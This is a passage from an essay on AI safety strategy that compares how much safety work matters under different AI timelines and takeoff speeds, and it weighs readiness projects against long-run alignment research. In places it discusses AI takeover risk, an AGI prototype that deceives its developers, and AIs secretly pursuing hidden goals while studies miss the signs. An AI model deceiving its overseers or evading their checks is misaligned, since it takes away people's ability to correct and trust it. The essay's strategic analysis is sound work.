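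It is unclear whether people could improve v more on longer timelines. They would understand the problems better, since researchers have analysed some of them in depth only in the last few years. But they might have less influence, since by 2045 a government or a Chinese company might run the most important project. So the conclusion depends mostly on p. If p were 60 per cent on a short timeline and 75 per cent on a long one, anyone whose ability to improve v would be more than a fifth lower on the long timeline would do better to aim at the short one.

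### What the future would be worth

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated v for the three dates. They assumed that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from the chance that it will be close to the best possible one, and that civilisation has to clear four hurdles to get there. Each percentage is the chance of clearing a hurdle after clearing the ones above it.

| Hurdle | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
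|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoid other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Give power to enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoid failures of reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, v | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

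Extreme concentration means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. People have good enough values if careful reflection would eventually lead them to the right ones. The last hurdle covers people who fix their values too early, as well as groups with different values who fail to reach deals that would benefit all of them. (Taylor's figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but the ranking stays the same.)

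MacAskill's totals are much lower than Taylor's, largely because he gives some weight to a strict view of which values are good enough. Only the ratios matter for choosing between dates. The future is worth 29 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one on Taylor's figures, and 54 per cent more on MacAskill's. To have more leverage in the 2027 scenario, someone would need to cut takeover risk by that much more there than in the 2035 one. To prefer 2045 to 2035, they would need to cut risk by 58 per cent more in 2045 on MacAskill's figures, and by 93 per cent more on Taylor's, or about 75 per cent after correcting Taylor's multiplication.

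The estimate for concentration of power shows why 2035, the middle date, comes out best. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, with a 22 per cent risk of a coup if it does. China has a 10 per cent chance of gaining that advantage, with about a 50 per cent risk of extreme concentration of power if it does. The total risk is about 24 per cent, mostly from an American coup. By 2045, China's chance of gaining the advantage is 50 per cent, America's is 35 per cent, and the risk of an American coup has fallen to 7 per cent. The total risk is then about 27 per cent, nine-tenths of it from China. In 2035 the total is about 20 per cent, because neither danger is at its worst.

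Taylor and MacAskill warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could have ranked the shortest timeline first. For example, if Taylor had given 2027 the same chances as 2035 on the last two hurdles, v would be 0.26 for 2027, almost the same as for 2035. Taylor calls several of these numbers "illegible guesses". Both authors had expected the longest timelines to come out best, and hadn't fully appreciated how much difference China would make. They think the numbers matter less than the general point that the value of preventing takeover depends on what comes after.

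The assumption that only a near-best future counts may matter more than any of the estimates. If a future without takeover is worth at least half as much as the best one, even if it misses a hurdle, v is about 0.61 in 2027 and 0.64 in 2035 on Taylor's figures. The extra risk reduction needed to justify aiming at 2027 then drops from 29 per cent to 5 per cent on Taylor's figures, and from 54 per cent to 2 per cent on MacAskill's. Anyone who thinks a merely decent future is worth that much can more or less ignore v and work wherever they can reduce takeover risk the most.

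### The case for short timelines

Others give shorter timelines much more weight. In *Timelines to what?*, on Multiplier, a blog associated with the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, tlevin (2026) gives work three times as much leverage if the important decisions come before 2029 as if they come between 2029 and 2036, and a third as much if they come later. tlevin favors shorter timelines because fewer people will be working on the problem, and because work is easier to aim when we probably know which companies, methods and political leaders will be involved. These very rough multipliers come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong.

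The post applies them to someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. The degree makes each later year of work 40 per cent more useful through 2036. Suppose 15 per cent of the important decisions about AI are made before 2029, 25 per cent in the next four years and 20 per cent in the four years after that. Without the degree, the person's work counts for 15 + 25 + 20, or 60. With it, they miss the first period and get 1.4 × 45, or 63. If work before 2029 has three times the leverage, the total without the degree rises to 90, while the total with it stays at 63. Any multiplier above 1.2 reverses the decision, so the result doesn't depend on tlevin's exact figure.

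In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney also thinks the reasons for acting on short timelines seem a bit stronger, and suggests planning for the date by which one thinks AI has about a 30 per cent chance of arriving. But like Taylor and MacAskill, Delaney wants people to specialise. Staff at AI companies and in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities.

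How dangerous someone thinks AI is should also affect their choice. In Delaney's account, a person who considers catastrophe unlikely should expect most of the danger to be in unusually short timelines, and work on those. A person who considers it very likely should look for scenarios that people might survive, which probably have longer timelines. The same reasoning gives an optimist a reason to prepare for fast takeoffs and a pessimist a reason to prepare for slower ones.

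### Which reasons apply to takeoff length

Besides the difficulty of each improvement, Taylor and MacAskill have another reason to expect later takeoffs to be slower. AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or helping to produce more of them. Improving software is the quickest of these and will probably be automated first. An early takeoff would therefore come mostly from better software, while a later one would be more likely to depend on factories.

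The post *conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* seems to contradict this. It argues that, for any given difficulty of building AGI, a gradual takeoff makes AGI arrive sooner, because useful early systems speed up research and attract investment. Commenters disputed this too. One pointed out that the extra investment might not help if the field already had all it could use.

But both claims can be true. Suppose that AGI would arrive in 2028 with a gradual takeoff or 2030 with a sudden one if it is easy to build, and in 2040 with a gradual takeoff or 2045 with a sudden one if it is hard. Gradual takeoffs come sooner at either level of difficulty. If easy AGI usually leads to a sudden takeoff and hard AGI to a gradual one, most late takeoffs will still be gradual. Timelines are then a rough guide to takeoff length, and each of Taylor and MacAskill's reasons needs checking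 separately.

| Reason | Does it apply to takeoff length? |
|---|---|
| Institutions have more warning and more chance to use AI labour | Yes |
| Weaker, trusted AI systems can keep constraining stronger ones | Yes |
| The world is exposed for longer to war and engineered pandemics before superintelligence | Yes, for the part of that exposure that comes during takeoff |
| Governments and others put more resources into safety | Partly: only resources added during takeoff count |
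| The safety field grows and science advances for another 8 to 18 years | No, because this happens before takeoff |
| China has a larger share of AI | Mostly no, because this depends on the date |
| Current training methods may be unusually safe | No, because this depends on the date |

If takeoff starts in 2027, the United States will be ahead at the start, whether the takeoff lasts a month or four years. The AI Futures Project puts Chinese models only about seven months behind, so China could catch up during a long takeoff. But the rise from 10 to 50 per cent in Taylor's estimates comes from eighteen extra years of development before the takeoff.

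If we keep Taylor's 2027 figures for which country gains the advantage and change only the risk of an American coup, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power rises from 76 per cent to about 87 and then 89 per cent. This overstates the effect of a slower takeoff, because the risk of a coup also falls when the world has had longer to prepare. Still, it suggests that a longer takeoff would tend to make the future better, without the drop at the far end that Taylor and MacAskill found for timelines.

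That would make somewhat longer takeoffs a better target for work against takeover. The earlier formula, which leaves out the value of the future, gave leverage of 0.44 in a one-year takeoff and 0.30 in a four-year one. Nobody has estimated how much better the future would be after the longer takeoff. If the difference were as large as Taylor's between 2027 and 2035, the four-year figure would rise to 0.38, still below the one-year figure of 0.44. With MacAskill's difference, it would rise to 0.46, slightly above that.

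The answer also differs between researchers and funders, because their work has different activation times. A researcher who already has access to the leading AI systems might need a month to get useful results, while a funder might need two years to turn money into working organisations. If others take two years to mobilise, the formula implies that the researcher's work matters most if takeoff lasts about five months, and the funder's if it lasts about two years.

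For trajectory work, the higher chance of avoiding takeover probably matters less when comparing takeoff lengths than when comparing timelines. On the earlier figures based on Bostrom's phases, the risk with prepared researchers is 28.5 per cent in a one-year takeoff and 18.8 per cent in a ten-year one. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore only 14 per cent higher in the longer takeoff, far too little to make up for nine more years of other people's work.

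A better reason to aim trajectory work at longer takeoffs is that others may be slow to do it. Taylor and MacAskill think extra warning helps most with dangers that almost everyone would want to prevent, such as pandemics and wars. They expect it to help less with concentration of power, even less with damage to public debate, and least with the corruption of people's values. If someone working on that last problem needed two years to have an effect, and others took ten years to mobilise, the formula would give a peak at about four and a half years.

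## Whether to favour readiness or long-run research

Even if leverage peaks in takeoffs of a few months to a few years, readiness could still be a worse choice than *long-run research*, meaning research on basic problems that produces results only after years of successive steps. The peak is where a given project does the most good, but choosing between projects requires comparing them in the same takeoff. Suppose an emergency plan would do 4 units of good in a one-year takeoff and 1 in a ten-year one, while a research project would do 5 and 10. The plan would have more leverage in the one-year takeoff, but the research would be the better choice in both.

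Long-run research also depends less on the length of takeoff than readiness does, because most of it happens beforehand. If takeoff starts in five years, a researcher who begins today has about five years to work if it lasts a week, and six if it lasts a year. An emergency team that can't act until takeoff starts has a week or a year. So the choice between readiness and long-run research depends heavily on how soon takeoff starts, and on how much of each kind of work people could leave until later.

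### Ord's five effects

In another 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord considered which work on reducing existential risk can wait. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. He described five ways the value of an hour's work depends on when somebody does it.

*Nearsightedness* is a reason to wait, because people understand a danger better as it gets closer and can target their work more accurately. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may find out later that another risk mattered more, that they chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

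Course setting, self-improvement and growth are reasons to start early, but mostly on work other than research into specific dangers. *Course setting* means finding out that people are heading in the wrong direction and redirecting them, which helps more the sooner it happens. *Self-improvement* means gaining lasting skills, efficiency or influence. *Growth* means using labour now to get more later, for example by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thinks an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

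*Serial depth* is the main reason to start specific research early. Some research has to be done in stages that each depend on the one before, so extra people can't shorten it by working in parallel. Ord was least certain about this effect, but examples from business suggested to him that such work needs a head start of at most a couple of years. If the same is true of AI safety, researchers could wait to start this work until takeoff began if takeoff lasted ten years, but not if it lasted one. But deep theory may well need more successive stages than business projects do.

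Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. But at the time, the median date surveyed experts gave for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. A movement that grows by 12 per cent a year is thirty times as large after thirty years, but only 1.4 times as large after three. Researchers can also now study systems that probably resemble the first AGI much more closely than anything available in 2014. Both changes make specific research a better use of time than it was in 2014. Ord expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from building a movement towards specialist technical work.

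Nearsightedness is a problem for readiness as well as research. An emergency plan is very specific, and one written around today's companies and models may not fit those that exist when takeoff starts. Ideally people would write the plan shortly before takeoff, but they may not know when takeoff will start. Money, political influence and trained people are safer to build up early, since they remain useful even if the danger takes an unexpected form.

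### What people can leave to later AI

A more radical argument for waiting is that superintelligent AI can solve humanity's other problems if it is aligned, and if it isn't, preparing for those problems was pointless. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse partly accept this argument in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, for example, spending more on searching for drugs by hand helps only until that AI arrives. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

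But MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several situations in which people can't wait. A problem may arrive before AI is good enough to solve it. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and if the same group controlled a later superintelligence, it would be little help in restoring the balance of power.

Some opportunities may also close early. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years.

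Some work takes a long time however much help people have. Institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and officials may not have time to learn the background once they have to make decisions. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) adds that more intelligence can't bring forward an election date set by a constitution, and "can't turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend". Cotra's examples of stockpiles and unfamiliar treaty proposals are also work of this kind.

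Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling all of them. They could therefore agree in advance that the winner will share, but once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has that reason to make the deal.

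The argument for intermediate takeoffs fits work with long lead times well. An institution that takes three years to set up has to exist before a one-year takeoff, but people could start on it during a ten-year one. The argument fits an agreement to share power less well, because the likely winner might be obvious six months into a ten-year takeoff. Anyone who started work on the agreement after that would have enough time but no chance of success. Early work on it could therefore have as much leverage in a ten-year takeoff as in a one-year one, or more.

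### Byrnes on the endgame

Byrnes uses the term "endgame safety" for safety work done in the last moments before, or even after, developers start running AI that could get irreversibly out of control. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, he accepts that some of this work is unavoidable, since nobody can check each line of an AGI's code for bugs before the code exists. But he objects to the argument that researchers will know more in the endgame, so people should move resources from research now to research then.

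Researchers in the endgame will also be short of time, because someone less careful may be about to deploy AGI. Hiring a hundred times as many people rarely makes a project a hundred times faster, and the later recruits would tend to know less and need training. Byrnes expects conceptual research to take years, and it may perhaps take more years for people to accept the results. He cites evolution and plate tectonics, which became generally accepted partly because their most stubborn opponents died.

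Byrnes also considers what happens if researchers see a failure but can't fix it. Suppose an AGI prototype reliably deceives its developers. They may not know how to stop it, or they may apply a patch that only makes the deception harder to catch. If they discover that their whole approach is wrong, they may not have time to start again. An emergency plan could stop the project, but it wouldn't give them a better design. Earlier theoretical work might have led them to a safer design while there was still time to adopt it.

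AI labour weakens some of these points, since a company can copy an AI worker instead of training recruits. AI may also speed up deep theory, at least on precisely stated questions. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord describes how AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody knew were related. He thinks choosing interesting questions and inventing new concepts take further skills, which AI had not yet shown when he spoke in July 2026.

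It is harder to see how AI would quickly get people to agree on counterintuitive ideas, or help a company catch up after changing its design in the middle of a race. Byrnes concludes only that some safety work has to happen now and some in the endgame, so people should plan for both. The need for late work is therefore no reason to postpone everything else, though this leaves open how much of each to do.

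### What unfinished research is good for

Theoretical research, once finished, could become a built-in safeguard that would work even in a one-week takeoff. The idea that safety work matters most in takeoffs of months to a few years depends on safeguards taking time to activate, so it is not an argument against such research.

Most basic research will probably be unfinished when takeoff starts. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that it can still be valuable, because people can ask AIs to continue it. Without even a partial theory, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to research on the foundations of agency and decision-making, which might have no practical use for decades if only humans worked on it.

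One commenter thought that short timelines still reduced the value of such research by a factor of about ten, because the same hours could go to monitoring existing systems or to policy, and worried that a flawed theory could steer AI researchers in the wrong direction. Another pointed out that AI companies might never assign their agents to a line of research that their leaders didn't respect. A third replied that outsiders could run agents on that research themselves as long as one leading company sold access to its models. But companies might stop selling access to their best models, or keep most of their computing power for their own research, so a researcher who is counting on AI to finish the work also needs some way of getting capable models to work on it.

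Whether early theory keeps its value depends on how human and AI research combine. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel describes two models in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. In the additive model, total research is the sum of human and AI contributions. If people contribute 10 units and AI contributes 990, one more human unit raises the total by 0.1 per cent. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, so their understanding multiplies what the AI can achieve. Raising that understanding from 10 units to 11 then raises the result by 10 per cent.

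In the additive model, a longer takeoff makes early work a smaller share of the total, which is the crowding in the earlier formula. In the multiplicative model, more AI labour makes early understanding more valuable, so its leverage need not fall in a long takeoff. The truth is probably in between, since people may also be able to learn what they need while AI does the research.

A commenter who replied to Gietelink Oldenziel doubted that human supervision would limit progress for long. The commenter would work instead on *scalable oversight*, or ways to supervise AI whose work people can't easily check. Better oversight would let people use stronger AI on any problem at the same risk. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that nobody can measure that risk scientifically without the kind of fundamental progress at issue. The commenter would also spend the time before takeoff on problems that will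 be hard to speed up with AI, such as policy, and on hard problems that a few years of effort could turn into ones AI can work on. If takeoff is near, long-run research may be most useful for turning vague problems into precise ones.

### Whether AI could redo the research cheaply

If AI will soon do safety research for a few dollars an hour, paying people to do it now may seem wasteful. There is good evidence for this for problems that have reliable tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten common faults in AI systems, including deception, flattery and making things up. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to invent training methods, try them on a small model and work to improve its scores on three to five tests.

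Chen and colleagues also collected ideas on seven of the faults from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven, the best AI method did better than the best human one, and the agents overtook the human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in AI use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Even so, the agents' methods worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. So people probably shouldn't spend years looking for a training method that AI could find in a weekend.

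The experiment also provides some evidence about Nesov's proposal. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas didn't improve the results. But all the agents first read a survey of earlier research, so this doesn't show that they could have managed without it. The problems were also already well defined, whereas Nesov was mainly concerned with problems that aren't.

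The agents depended on people having built good tests beforehand. When they worked towards only one test for a fault, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. This strengthens the earlier case for preparing good evaluations before takeoff. *We should try to automate AI safety work ASAP* similarly recommends preparing ways to judge AI's work, as well as projects defined well enough to hand over to AI.

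For many important questions, nobody knows how to build such a test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. If people train AI to satisfy human reviewers on these tasks, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss.

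Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose ten studies look for signs that a new AI is secretly pursuing its own goals, and each has a 50 per cent chance of missing them. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss the signs is about one in a thousand. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how AI behaves, which has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and all fail if it is. The chance that all ten miss the signs is then just over 10 per cent, about a hundred times higher. AI researchers with the same training may share many such assumptions.

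In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a mistake in alignment research could lead people to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone notices the mistake. They recommend more research on scalable oversight and on predicting how AI trained on easy tasks will behave on hard ones. People can use AI to help with this research, but they can't wait for AI to do it all, because they need the results to know how far to trust the AI. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* goes further and says that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms". Building the AI that does the research would be the last alignment work people did, so they would have to get it right themselves.

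Even where AI can do the work, people may be slow to use it. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes a rough calculation by Ryan Greenblatt in which AI makes research three times as fast for a year, then ten times as fast for another year. He thinks safety precautions, slow adoption and the difficulty of speeding up safety work might halve the benefit, leaving about six extra years' worth of progress. If better preparation recovered half the loss, it would add roughly another three years' worth.

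The prospect of AI doing research cheaply is a good reason to stop doing some safety research by hand, but not to stop all long-run research. David Demitri Africa recommends that the field stop funding people mainly to carry out experiments and instead invest in senior researchers with good judgement. He thinks AI can already suggest precise versions of vague safety concerns but can't yet judge whether those versions capture what people are worried about, and he doesn't expect this to change within 18 months. This forecast could go out of date quickly, so people who rely on it should check it often.

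### Six projects compared

Readiness projects differ from one another almost as much as they differ from long-run research. The lead times in the table are rough estimates of how long people would need to produce something useful from scratch. The estimates for triggers draw on recent American AI laws and on the delay before METR's review of Anthropic's risk report.

| Project | Lead time | Activation time | Use in a one-week takeoff | Use in a one-year takeoff | Use in a ten-year takeoff |
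|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans | 3 to 12 months | Hours to days | Some, if someone has authority to act at once | High | Low, because people can write better ones |
| Triggers for action | 1 to 2 years | 2 weeks to 4 months | None, unless the response is automatic | High, if people can confirm the event quickly | Low to moderate, because the trigger may go out of date |
| Reserved computing power | 6 months to 2 years | Days to weeks | Very low, because research takes longer | High | Low, because people can buy or build more |
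| Trained officials | 1 to 3 years | Days to weeks | Low | High | Moderate, because others can train but may miss early decisions |
| Evaluation tools | Weeks to 3 years | Days | Some, if they can stop a release | High | Moderate, because AI outgrows them but people can build on them |
| Basic alignment theory | 5 to 20 years, perhaps far less with AI | None if built in, otherwise months to years | High if built in, otherwise none | High if built in, otherwise low to moderate | Moderate to high, unless AI can soon redo it |

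Trained officials are a good example of readiness that suits a one-year takeoff. Suppose training takes two years and officials then need a month to get started. In a one-year takeoff, officials trained beforehand can work for eleven months, while those who start training when takeoff begins won't finish before it ends. In a ten-year takeoff, officials who start training on the first day still have nearly eight years to use what they learn. In a one-week takeoff, even officials trained beforehand don't have time to get started.

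Readiness loses most of this advantage if people can improvise it during takeoff. AI could draft a good emergency plan in an hour. If officials could then approve it within two weeks, writing it in advance would save only two weeks of a one-year takeoff. The plan is worth preparing early if it takes months to decide who has the authority to shut down a data centre, get several agencies to accept that decision and practise the shutdown. People should spend their time on those steps and leave most of the drafting to AI.

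A company's willingness to redirect resources to safety can also matter more than the time it takes. A company that owns its chips could move them to safety research in an afternoon, but it might refuse to do so in the middle of a race. A binding commitment made earlier could therefore be very valuable.

A project can also fail because people can't use it in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a "trigger point" that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, since people may not react to a series of small advances. Confirming that AI has reached it could take months, so a less precise trigger that people could confirm in a week might be better. Officials also need both training and permission to use good AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in March 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the most powerful models available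 to the public.

A simple calculation, like the earlier one for unprepared researchers, shows that early preparation gains the largest share of takeoff when takeoff lasts as long as a project's lead time and activation time combined. The best-suited takeoff length is therefore 25 months for the officials and 16 days for an emergency plan that takes two weeks to write and approve and two days to use.

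If basic theory takes ten years to develop and six months to apply, work on it has the most leverage when takeoff lasts ten and a half years. If AI can cut the ten years to one, that length falls to eighteen months. Basic theory could therefore have the most leverage in an intermediate takeoff, while some emergency plans have the most in a much shorter takeoff. This calculation leaves out how much good each project does, and a good theory might prevent a catastrophe that the best-trained officials could not.

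So a peak in the middle favours readiness only for projects that people could use before takeoff ended but could not produce quickly once it began. The research behind the Covid-19 mRNA vaccines was long-run research when scientists did it, and it met both conditions because it took years to do but only about eleven months to turn into an authorised vaccine.

### Acting on broad timelines

Long-run research may also fail to help because takeoff starts before it is finished. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that people should neither ignore this risk nor plan as if they knew the date. His 80 per cent range for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of short timelines, spreads his estimates widely. He gives AI that matches the top human experts a 28 per cent chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35 per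 cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after that and 24 per cent later. On these estimates, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 per cent chance of being wrong.

Ord also rejects waiting until the uncertainty goes away, because by then only hasty responses may be possible. He says uncertainty doesn't entitle people to choose whichever date they find convenient, and compares doing so to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

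Ord's example of a long project is a book, which takes about five years to go from planning to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He once thought there wasn't time to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field, doing basic research, training students or rising to a senior job in government.

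If transformative AI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving within five years, the book keeps 40 per cent of its value and has to be two and a half times as good to match a project that has its effect immediately. If the chance is 80 per cent, it has to be five times as good. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose half its value, but points out that it would still be the better choice if it had 10 or 100 times the impact. Few projects do, though some new organisations and research fields might.

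Fewer people work on AI safety now than will later, so direct work may be more valuable now. Ord thinks this effect is sometimes larger than the risk of finishing too late. Taking both into account, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain their best option about half the time.

Preparation can also be wasted if takeoff is too short. The rough estimate from Greenblatt's forecast, with the wider spread, gives a 14 per cent chance that takeoff lasts less than three months. A preparation that needs three months to have any effect would then keep 86 per cent of its value, ignoring what other people do. By that measure it is slightly safer than Ord's book, and much safer for someone who expects transformative AI within a few years.

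These figures may understate the value of an unfinished research project, which AI researchers could continue, and overstate the value of a finished emergency plan, which could go out of date before it is needed. Someone who expects takeoff within two years should lean strongly towards readiness, while someone who shares Ord's odds has good reason to support a lot of slower work as well.

Ord thinks governments should do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving soon, but that people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. He wants governments and the safety community together to make sure that somebody is preparing for every plausible arrival date, with individuals specialising rather than dividing their time among all of them. In his view, people who can achieve something now should keep doing it, and those with a rare chance to build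 an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. If it does, they may feel foolish, but that wouldn't show that they had chosen badly.
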